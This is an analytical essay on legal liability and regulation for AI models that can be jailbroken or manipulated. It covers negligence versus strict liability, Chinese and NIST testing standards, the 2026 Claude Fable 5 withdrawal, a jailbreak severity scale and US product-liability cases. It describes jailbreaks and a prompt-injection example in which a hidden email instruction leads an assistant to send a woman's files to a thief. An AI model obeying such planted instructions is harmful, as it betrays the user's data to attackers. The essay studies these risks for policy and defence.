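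In the earlier example, $2 million of expected harm remains after the first extra month of testing. Strict liability would move that cost to the developer from the victims, who bear it under negligence law. The developer should pay for the month under either rule, since it costs $2 million and saves $3 million in expected damages. But suppose the release is worth $3 million to the developer before these costs. Under negligence, the developer makes $1 million and releases the model, but under strict liability it expects to lose $1 million and holds the model back.

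Whether the company should hold back depends on what the public would lose. If other people would gain $5 million in benefits that the company cannot charge for, strict liability has prevented a release worth $4 million overall. This is Ramakrishnan's main objection. Weil answers that governments should subsidise the kinds of AI development that benefit the public. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how the model handles particular requests. A developer that must pay whenever a poisoner misuses advice about doses, but earns nothing extra for helping a nurse, has a reason to make the model refuse both.

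In a manuscript from July 2026 that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" when AI causes harm that current science cannot predict or prevent, because no court can name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be negligent. He cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by calling its model's dangerous behaviour unpredictable. Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger, although a jury may hesitate to call a popular product too dangerous to sell.

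Courts are unlikely to adopt strict liability for misuse on their own. They have generally refused to apply it to sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to users. In gun cases, they have reasoned that the danger comes from improper use. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, also excludes activities in common use from strict liability, and that exclusion may become easier to apply to AI as dangerous abilities spread to more models. A legislature could impose strict liability despite these obstacles, but it would have to decide which abilities trigger it. Ramakrishnan asks whether the ability to find flaws in complicated software would qualify, and whether finding them in simple software would be enough.

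For the largest harms, the limit on what a company can pay complicates the choice between the two rules. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. It can choose between three levels of safeguards:

| Safeguards | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected damages the company would actually pay | Total cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
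| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the basic safeguards are the cheapest choice for the company. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives it a better incentive, because it can escape liability by being careful. If a court would accept the advanced safeguards as reasonable, the company pays $50 million for them and owes nothing more, which is less than the $60 million it would expect to pay with the basic ones. But under the Hand formula, reasonable care requires the comprehensive safeguards, because they cost another $150 million and prevent a further $800 million in expected damage. If courts insist on those, the company does better to buy the basic safeguards and risk bankruptcy. On these figures, negligence gives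 the company a better incentive than strict liability only if courts require less than the formula does.

Ramakrishnan concludes that neither kind of liability can replace rules that developers must follow before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he wrote that detailed regulation of AI might be premature, but he now considers it urgent.

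## Can a law or technical standard say in advance how much robustness is enough?

A jury decides what counted as reasonable testing only after someone has been hurt, but developers and the people their models might harm would like to know before release. Governments can set a score that a model must reach, as China has done, or prescribe the steps a developer should take, as a US agency has in draft. They can grade jailbreaks by how dangerous they are, which Anthropic proposed after a dispute with the US government in June 2026. They can also protect developers from lawsuits if a private body has certified them.

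Under any robustness requirement, a developer should be able to tell whether it has complied, and a company with an easily manipulated model should not be able to pass. The requirement should also remain useful after attackers learn new techniques. It is hard to meet all three conditions at once.

### A pass mark

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. It developed from TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports the registration and testing of those services. Its duties fall on whoever offers the service to the public, which may be the developer or a deployer. Assessors draw questions at random from three banks:

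| What the test measures | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of 31 listed risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90 percent free of them |
| Whether the model refuses what it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Whether the model answers what it should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5 percent refused |

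The 90 percent mark is in the main text. The sizes of the question banks and the two refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods, which also calls for new questions at least once a month. The third test is a good idea because without it a company could pass by making its model refuse nearly everything.

But none of the questions has to be an attack. A model could refuse every harmful question as written, answer all of them once a user pasted in a well-known jailbreak, and still score 100 percent on the second test. The standard separately requires monitoring of what users type to prevent "injection attacks" and "adversarial attacks". Assessors check for a monitoring system, a detection method and logs. They don't have to attempt any attacks, and there is no minimum success rate for this duty.

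An overall percentage can also hide a complete failure on one subject. The refusal bank must cover 17 kinds of risk with at least 20 questions on each. Suppose 20 of its 500 questions concern terrorism, and a model answers all 20 but refuses the other 480. Its refusal rate is 96 percent, which is high enough to pass. If assessors draw 300 questions at random, the model will pass about 19 times in 20. The larger bank is unlikely to reveal the failure either, because only 50 of its 2,000 questions need to concern terrorism.

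In case A, where a man jailbroke a chatbot and injured his neighbour, his request would probably count as endangering another person's health. The 2,000-question bank must cover that risk, but the refusal bank need not. The list of 31 risks begins with subverting state power and does not mention hacking or weapons, though it has a catch-all for other content that Chinese law prohibits.

A provider that assesses itself can write its own questions and has an incentive to make them easy. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud were among the organisations that drafted the standard. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated it, questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

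Some of these faults are easy to repair. A regulator could keep the questions secret, include attacks, and require a separate pass for each kind of harm. It could also measure the effort needed to break a model instead of a percentage. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for NIST, has built a system that generates attacks, varies the ones that work best, and records how much searching it takes to break a model. NIST (2026) warns that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models withstand attackers who adapt. CAISI also has agreements that waive terms of service so that its staff may try to jailbreak models. A legislature could therefore require a model to withstand a search for successful attacks, of a stated length, by an official tool.

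Such a mark would be much harder to game than a bank of plain questions, and it would stay current as long as officials kept improving the tool. It would be less predictable, though, because a model that passed in March might fail in June after the tool improved. A developer could reasonably complain that nobody can design for a test that does not exist yet. Somebody must also choose the maximum failure rate. A rate of 5 percent may be tolerable for insults but is far too high for nerve agents, so a single mark for all harms will be wrong for most of them.

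### A prescribed process

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) gives developers seven objectives instead of setting scores. These run from identifying, before training a model, how people might misuse it, to disclosing how the company managed that risk.

The part on adversarial testing is the most useful here. A developer first describes who might misuse the model, what tasks they would have to complete and what harm would follow. It then gives testers a definite goal, such as completing one of those tasks, and compares their skill, time and money with the attacker's. If the attacker would have more of any of these, the developer compensates by giving the testers extra access to the model or by splitting a hard task into easier pieces. The testers should know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker would, and they should have no incentive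 to fail. The developer should consider waiving its terms of service and the testers' legal liability. It should also consider testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and inside a finished product.

Suppose the likely attacker is a gang that can spend three months on a jailbreak, while the developer can only have a team try for two weeks. If the team fails, that alone is little evidence that the gang would fail too. It is stronger evidence if the team was attacking a version with one layer of safeguards switched off. The jailbreak provision in the EU's Code of Practice does not call for developers to compare their testers with likely attackers in this way.

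The guidance does not specify how much robustness is enough. Suppose two developers follow every step, and each finds a universal jailbreak in its model after 40 hours. One releases its model and the other delays. Both could claim to have followed the guidance, because NIST asks only for safeguards "proportionate to the model's misuse risk" and lets organisations meet the objectives in a manner "they deem appropriate". The reason, which NIST acknowledges, is that safeguards are "often brittle" and the methods for evaluating them are "nascent". NIST gives the example of models that refuse a harmful request until someone rephrases it or adds some text.

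A company can also follow a process superficially. It might plan for amateurs when it should plan for organised criminals, or hire testers who are unlikely to succeed. Records help guard against this. NIST asks for a record of each team's goal, expertise, resources, access and time, along with its results. If a developer wrote that it feared organised criminals and then hired two students for an afternoon, a jury could conclude that the testing was inadequate. A process also goes out of date more slowly than a bank of questions, since it requires the developer to match whatever attackers can currently do.

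The guidance never became a settled standard, as far as the public record shows. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on the second draft of the guidance, AI 800-1, until March 15, 2025. Within days of the draft's release, President Trump revoked a Biden executive order that was part of its legal basis. Digital Policy Alert's regulation tracker, in *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, later showed NIST still processing the comments. NIST's March 2026 overview lists newer publications on automated testing, statistics and monitoring after release, but no final version of AI 800-1.

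In November 2026 the agency opened another consultation, which runs until February 22. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" is short for super intelligence) is also a draft. It covers uplift, or how much more a person can do with a model than without it.

All of this guidance is voluntary, so a developer that ignores it breaks no law. But in a negligence case, a claimant could use even an abandoned draft to show what a careful developer could have known by January 2025. The developer would answer that the government had not yet settled its own position.

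### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about whether one jailbreak was serious enough to take a model off the market, and they had no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is.

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it to defend their software. Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon called officials in Washington. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative or at the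 government's request.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invoked national security powers and ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and that officials had not previously told it of any threat to national security.

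Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* quotes the company describing the finding as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made the same argument in calls with senior officials. Mowshowitz (2026) was blunter the day after the order. In *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, he wrote that no good policy comes out shortly after 5pm on a Friday, and pointed out that the order cut off even Anthropic's own foreign employees.

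Anthropic later supported its objection with tests. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reports that every model Anthropic tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. If so, even with Fable 5 withdrawn, attackers could get from other models everything Amazon had shown it could provide.

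This is good evidence about the outputs in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what the same trick might have produced with more work. Anthropic says the underlying model finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Three days after release, nobody could be sure how much a bypass would let users do. Officials had some reason to worry, but much less reason to give the company only an hour and a half, or to distinguish between users by nationality, since a jailbreak works just as well for American criminals.

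Anthropic's account is also open to question. Anthropic described what Amazon's method unlocked as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". Shortly afterwards, it published a list of what Fable 5's filters are supposed to stop. There it classed developing exploits as "high-risk dual use", which it aims to block, and put finding flaws that other models can already find in a milder class. Most of what Amazon reported fits the milder class, but the demonstration code arguably counts as exploit development.

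To restore access, Anthropic trained a new filter on the behaviour in the report. The filter blocks Amazon's method in more than 99 percent of cases and passes the request to an older model. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. The Miami Herald reports that CAISI approved the new ones before the controls were lifted, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers thought both sets were extraordinarily strong. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Lutnick cited "significant progress" in a letter to Anthropic. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

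The 99 percent figure is a pass mark for a single attack that the developer already knew about. The filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic already set its filters to block many requests that are probably innocent, so that someone who gets slightly past them still reaches only innocent material. It had made this "safety margin" wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. If Anthropic is right about the Amazon report, the extra false alarms come from closing a gap that was never dangerous.

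Anthropic also made the government four commitments:

- early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release
- quick notice of significant jailbreaks, with new safeguards shared for independent testing
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a common, voluntary standard for the industry

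Early access resembles what the June executive order asked of developers. The government got these promises by using a power designed to control exports, and it published no test for when it would use that power again. A rival could not learn from the episode what sort of jailbreak would lead the government to act against its own model. Anthropic wrote that such rules belong in regulation that applies equally to every developer of the most advanced models.

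### Grading jailbreaks by severity

Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that it had worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
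| Breadth | The method works on one flaw only | It works on many kinds of target or attack |
| Ease of weaponization | A working attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the method takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The method is already public |

The scores add up to one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or widely known it is. Otherwise, the total sets the minimum level. Assessors may raise the level, for instance when a fix will take a long time or when one jailbreak can be combined with another, but they may not lower it.

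Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and it had found the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious, because it would have given an attacker a way into a great many systems. If a jailbroken model produced the same output today, the attacker would gain nothing, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell, and the level would be CJS-0.

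This is a sensible way to measure added harm. NIST's draft guidance also counts only the risk that a model adds to what people can already do, and SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. The scale also gives a developer and a government something more specific to argue about than the word "narrow". If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score at or near zero. But Anthropic had an interest in a low score, because it had just lost its best model for nearly three weeks over that jailbreak.

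A worse consequence of the moving baseline is that each developer has less to fix as the industry becomes more careless. Suppose three companies release models that write working exploits for anyone who asks. A jailbreak that makes a fourth company's model do the same then scores zero, because attackers could have used the other three. Judge Hand refused to let a whole industry set its own standard in *The T. J. Hooper*, and a regulator that adopted this scale would need a way to do the same. It could fix the baseline for certain harms by law, or measure the gain against tools other than AI models.

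The scale also grades only the jailbreaks that somebody has found. A model that nobody has seriously attacked will have no graded jailbreaks, so a law would need to combine the scale with a duty to search for them. Nobody has to act on a grade, either, until someone attaches consequences to it. Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. A legislature could go further and prohibit release while a known CJS-3 jailbreak remains unfixed, or require developers to report a CJS-4 within a day. A rule like that would fill the gap in California's and New York's reporting duties.

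A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own models can bias the result. The ban on lowering the total gives only limited protection, because the four scores that make up the total and the choice of tools for comparison are also matters of judgment. An outside body could do the grading, though this would add some delay. The scale keeps up with new attacks better than a bank of questions does, because a new kind of attack can be scored without writing a new rule.

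As drafted, the scale covers only hacking and does not help the neighbour in case A. Case B, in which a thief hid instructions in an email and a woman's AI assistant sent him her files, involves prompt injection rather than a jailbreak. But the axes would suit prompt injection rather well. An email that worked the first time on every assistant built on the same model, and took no skill to send, would score high on breadth and ease. Its discoverability score would jump when someone posted the text online.

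A US policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have the government grade models instead of jailbreaks. NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish hazard levels within six months, with the safeguards required at each level. Independent examiners would check these safeguards from inside the companies. The proposal borrows this approach from nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, where a higher hazard category brings stricter safeguards. It also argues that courts face more uncertainty about liability without common standards.

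Public levels would be clearer than anything a company wrote for itself, and would give a developer less say over its own grade. But AI safeguards are harder to specify in advance than those at nuclear facilities. Engineers know how thick a concrete wall must be to stop a given amount of radiation, while nobody can say with similar confidence which filters will stop a given attacker. The safeguards required at level three, for example, would still need a test of whether they work.

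### Certification in exchange for protection

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who went on to advise the Trump White House on AI, would leave that test to private bodies. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that the government license organisations to write safety standards and audit developers against them. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that passed would get a safe harbour from lawsuits by people injured because a customer misused the model. The protection would not cover reckless or deceitful conduct, and the government could revoke the licence of a body that let its members break the rules.

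Certification by a private body offers speed and expertise. A legislature may take years to amend a statute, while a private body could rewrite its tests whenever someone published a new attack. A certified developer would also know whether it had done enough, which it cannot know while juries in fifty states can disagree about what a reasonable company would have done.

The quality of the standards would depend on who pays for them. If several bodies compete for developers' business, the one with the easiest audit has an advantage. Credit rating agencies were in this position before 2008, when the banks that created mortgage securities also paid for the ratings. Ball's answer is that a lax body could lose its licence. That threat is real, but revoking a licence could at once remove protection from every developer the body had certified, so officials may hesitate to do it over one bad audit.

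In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han mathematically model the incentives of private regulators in a related scheme, where AI companies buy oversight from a licensed market. They warn that paying regulators only for the violations they catch can backfire, because companies learn how closely they are being checked and adjust their behaviour to match, which leaves the regulators little reason to invent better tests. They propose that the government instead pay regulators by default and withhold the money from those that miss something they should have caught. The same approach would suit certifiers of AI models, since a universal jailbreak found a week after certification is a fairly clear sign that the certifier missed something.

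Certifiers might also have the close ties to developers that worry Ramakrishnan in expert witnesses. A more basic objection is that the safe harbour weakens the incentive to take worthwhile precautions that the standard omits. In the earlier example, another month of testing would cost the developer $2 million and spare the public $3 million in expected harm. Negligence law gives the developer a reason to do that testing whether or not any standard mentions it. Under the safe harbour, a developer whose certifier doesn't require the extra month saves $2 million, and future victims bear the $3 million. Developers would then do no more than the standard requires. In case A, the neighbour would lose his claim against a certified developer unless he could prove something like recklessness. He would be left to sue the man who attacked him, who may have no money. Weil, who favours strict liability,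 would presumably think this changes developers' liability in the wrong direction.

Ohio has tried a weaker version for data security. Under a 2018 statute, a company that suffers a data breach has a defence to negligence claims if its security programme "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The company must prove that it conformed, so the injured person can still contest the defence. But instead of disputing whether the security was reasonable, the parties now dispute whether the programme reasonably conformed to a document that leaves most choices to the company.

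Whatever legal protection comes with certification, the certifier still has to decide when a model passes, using a score, a process, a severity scale or some mixture of them. A safe harbour therefore changes who sets the standard, and leaves injured people to bear their own losses if that standard is too low. A legislature that wanted to reward careful developers could offer less protection than Ball proposes. It could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, but let a claimant rebut that presumption by showing that the company knew of a serious jailbreak and did not fix it.

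## Can a model that was manipulated be a defective product under US law?

In a product liability case, the jury judges the product rather than the company's conduct, which is the issue in a negligence case. This could help someone injured with the aid of a model that was easy to manipulate even though its developer had tested it carefully. But a court would first have to accept that a model is a product, and the developer may have a defense under a federal statute or the Constitution.

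### Is a model a product?

Judges developed product liability for things like cars and water heaters, and they have usually refused to extend it to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms, holding that the information in the book was not a product. A chatbot is harder to classify because it is commercial software, but it mostly supplies words.

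The leading ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot's developer, Character Technologies, and Google. Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to go ahead. She did not decide whether Garcia's allegations were true, because at that stage she had to assume they were.

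Conway relied on earlier cases that treated harm from software's ideas differently from harm from its design. One court had held that a video game was not a product when a mother alleged that it had inspired a player to stab her son, because the harm came from the game's ideas. But a Florida trial court had treated the ride-hailing company Lyft's app as a product when an injured person alleged that it had distracted a driver. Conway held that Character.AI, the chatbot app, was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained that the app did not check users' ages, that its characters imitated human mannerisms, and that users could not exclude indecent content, and Conway counted all three as design choices.

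In case A, where a man jailbroke a chatbot and injured his neighbour, the neighbour should therefore complain that the developer released the chatbot with a filter that a well-known jailbreak could defeat, rather than that the chatbot gave dangerous advice. This complaint is fairly close to the one in *Garcia* about the missing control over indecent content, since both concern what the system failed to block.

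Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He has a point about case A, where the filter was weak only because of the words it let through. The distinction works much better in case B, where a thief's email tricked a woman's AI assistant into sending him her files. She is complaining about something the assistant did, and nobody was harmed by reading its output. More claims will resemble hers as models take more actions on people's behalf.

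### What courts have decided since

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats *Garcia* as confirmation that courts are extending design-focused analysis to AI, but one trial judge's preliminary ruling is limited support for that conclusion. Judge Conway declined in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early. Character.AI later settled, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026).

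California could produce a more authoritative answer. In February 2026 a judge there ordered the coordination of a group of lawsuits against OpenAI as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026), though that title does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases and notes that OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service". There does not appear to be a ruling in these cases yet on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

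Other California rulings are mixed. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a judge tentatively held that merely alleging that the Uber app was a product was enough for a claim to proceed until the evidence came in. In another case, the court would not extend product liability to social media, but in March 2026 the jury still found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Claimants can therefore win by proving negligence, even if they can't persuade a judge that software is a product.

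In April 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco also let a separate suit against OpenAI proceed over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother, Suzanne Adams (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The judge decided only that the case need not wait for a state lawsuit about her death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI in October, so judges will have many more chances to rule.

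Suits by non-users matter most for case A. The plaintiff in *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) was not the user, and she claims both a design defect and a failure to warn. If a court accepts that a model is a product, her claims should not fail just because she was not a customer. Florida extended strict product liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976, and other states had already done the same.

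### When another company built the product

Conway also allowed a claim that Google had supplied a component of Character.AI. The maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it took a substantial part in building the component into a product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the underlying technology and supplied computing services that the app could not have existed without. Conway noted that the claim would have failed if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to what Google had made public.

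Goldman worries that any developer that licenses a model could be strictly liable for whatever goes wrong in other companies' products, and that developers would respond by no longer licensing their models. The ruling does not go that far, because it depended on allegations about Google's close involvement. In case B, however, the woman could argue that the model was defective because it obeyed instructions hidden in an email. The developer would answer that the model was safe for many uses and that the deployer chose to connect it to an inbox without requiring her approval before it sent files. A jury could reasonably blame both the developer and the deployer.

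### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from most claims that treat them as the publisher of information somebody else provided. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a California judge applied it to a suit over fraudulent third-party apps in Google's app store. A chatbot's developer has a weaker claim to this protection because its own model composes the answers.

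The developer could reply that the user wrote the prompt and that other people wrote the training data. But the man in case A did not write the advice he received. The defence would be stronger if the model had copied a web page word for word. In case B the thief did write the email, but the woman is suing over what the assistant did after reading it. Stan reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. In *Garcia* the defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

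Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech. She reasoned that speech expresses something, and cited a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model.

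Goldman thinks this is plainly wrong, because speech means stringing words together. The free-speech group FIRE calls Conway's analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and the think tank AEI warns that rulings like hers could deter the development of AI tools. The critics probably have the better argument about chatbot conversations. People use them to learn and to discuss ideas, and a listener's interest in those ideas does not depend on who composed the sentences.

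But treating the output as speech would not end the case. American law allows damages for fraud and defamation, which people usually commit with words. *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Google was ordered in July 2026 to defend a suit over false statements its AI had generated about a conservative activist. In 1997 a federal appeals court let the relatives of three murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual that the killer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. A developer that trained its model to refuse to help them has a much better defence, particularly if the claimant wants to hold it liable without proof of fault.

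The First Amendment is a greater obstacle when the information is lawful and useful to many people, because the threat of damages could lead developers to withhold it from everyone. It is much less of an obstacle in case B, because transferring stolen files is not protected speech. OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence in the Florida State University shooting case, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the claimant opposes it.

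### Manufacturing defects

American law recognises three kinds of product defect, and liability is clearly strict only for manufacturing defects. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's own design, as a cracked bottle does. Weak safeguards rarely qualify, because every user gets the same model with the same weakness.

An exception could arise if a developer's filter failed to load on one group of servers, so that customers whose conversations went through those servers got something worse than the developer intended. That looks like a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked bottle, and the developer could not escape liability by showing how carefully it had tested the filter.

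A claimant might extend this argument by saying that the developer intended the model to refuse harmful requests, so every successful jailbreak is a departure from the design. Courts are unlikely to accept this, since it would turn almost every software flaw into a manufacturing defect. The model in case A worked exactly as its developer built it, and the complaint is that the developer should have built it differently.

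### Design defects

States use two main tests for that complaint. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) discusses how the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager, used this test in their suit against OpenAI over his death. The test suits case B very well, since most people who buy an email assistant would expect it not to send their private files to a stranger who asks for them.

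Case A is harder, because ordinary consumers have no settled view on how many hours a jailbreak should take. They may expect a chatbot to refuse a plain request for help with an assault, but not to withstand an expert. California limits the consumer expectations test to products whose safety jurors can judge from everyday experience, which would often rule it out for jailbreaks. Perversely, as more people learn that chatbots are easy to jailbreak, they expect less, and a weak safeguard becomes harder to call defective under this test.

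Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits compared with a safer design. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* requires the claimant to show that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and many states follow it. Others, including California and Florida, do not always require such proof.

The most promising alternative is a stronger classifier, a better filter for harmful requests and answers. Suppose it would cost the developer $4 million a year, prevent $10 million in injuries, and block a million more harmless requests, each worth $2 to its user. The total cost would be $6 million, less than the injuries prevented, so leaving the classifier out would make the design defective. If it would instead block four million more harmless requests, the total cost would be $12 million and the original design would be acceptable.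 The outcome can therefore depend as much on evidence about false alarms as on evidence about attacks.

The neighbour must also show that the classifier would have stopped this particular man. This may be easier than proving a similar point about a car crash, because an expert can replay the man's jailbreak many times with and without the new classifier, while repeating a crash a thousand times with a different fuel tank would be expensive. The replay works only if someone kept the conversation and the developer kept that version of the system.

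A rival's more robust model, such as either of the two that withstood FAR.AI's attacks, proves that greater resistance is possible. But another company can't simply adopt a whole model as a design change. The rival may have used different training data, accepted more false alarms or spent more on computing. A claimant would need an expert to identify the part that made the difference and show that the defendant could have added it, even though the rival may keep its methods secret.

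National Law Review suggests that generative AI may not fit the usual analysis, because nobody programs a specific answer. It quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote that nobody knows at a precise level why such a system chooses certain words. This is a difficulty for claims about how a developer should have trained a model, but much less so for claims about filters, account monitoring or user confirmation steps, because engineers can add or remove these and measure what changes.

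A delayed release is not by itself an alternative design, because waiting does not change the product. The claimant would have to show what problem the developer would have found in the extra time and how it would have fixed it. If no fix existed, the better claim is that the developer was negligent in releasing the model at all. The *Restatement* allows that some designs are so dangerous and so useless that the claimant need not show a safer alternative, and gives an exploding cigar as an example. A general-purpose chatbot has too many legitimate uses to fall into that category, though a model sold mainly for harassment might.

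Courts normally judge a product as it was when it left the maker's control. That rule works for an open-weight model, which leaves the developer's control when someone downloads it, but it is harder to apply to a model that runs on the developer's own servers, which the developer still controls and can change every day. If someone publishes a jailbreak in March and a user harms someone with it in May, the injured person can argue that the court should judge the model as the developer offered it in May.

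### Warnings

A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a foreseeable danger. Warning the man in case A that people can jailbreak the chatbot would not have stopped him, because he wanted to jailbreak it. A detailed warning might even have helped him. The neighbour never used the chatbot, so he would not have seen a warning on its screen, and he could have done little to protect himself if he had.

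Claimants must normally show that a warning would have prevented the injury. In *Garcia*, Sewell's mother alleged that she would have kept him off the app if she had known its dangers, and Judge Conway found this sufficient. That argument depends on a parent who could act on the warning, so a stranger's failure-to-warn claim will usually fail unless someone was in a similar position.

Warnings could help more in case B. The developer could tell the deployer that the model sometimes obeys instructions in emails, and the deployer could then limit what the assistant may send without approval. A warning to the woman would be less useful, because she bought the assistant to read her email and cannot inspect every message for hidden text first. Under the *Restatement*, a maker cannot rely on a warning when it could reasonably have designed the danger out, so a warning in the terms of service should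 not excuse a missing confirmation step.

### Testing, safety statutes and the meaning of "strict"

A developer cannot defend a dangerous design by saying it never looked for the danger. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for Clarence Borel, an insulation worker made ill by asbestos, and ruled that manufacturers must test their products and keep up with the science. The *Restatement* likewise treats a seller as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed.

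A court could therefore treat a jailbreak as known to the developer, even if no one at the company had tried it, if reasonable adversarial testing would have uncovered it. If finding it took experts months and a previously unknown technique, the risk may not have been foreseeable. But poor testing is not itself a defect, so a developer that did no testing would still win if the claimant could not identify both a flaw that testing would have exposed and a reasonable way to fix it.

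The risk-utility test makes design liability look much like negligence, because the jury weighs foreseeable danger against the cost of preventing it, as it would under the Hand formula. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.* alleges defective design and inadequate warnings under both strict liability and negligence. The debate between Weil and Ramakrishnan mostly concerns a stricter rule, under which a developer would be liable even if no better design existed.

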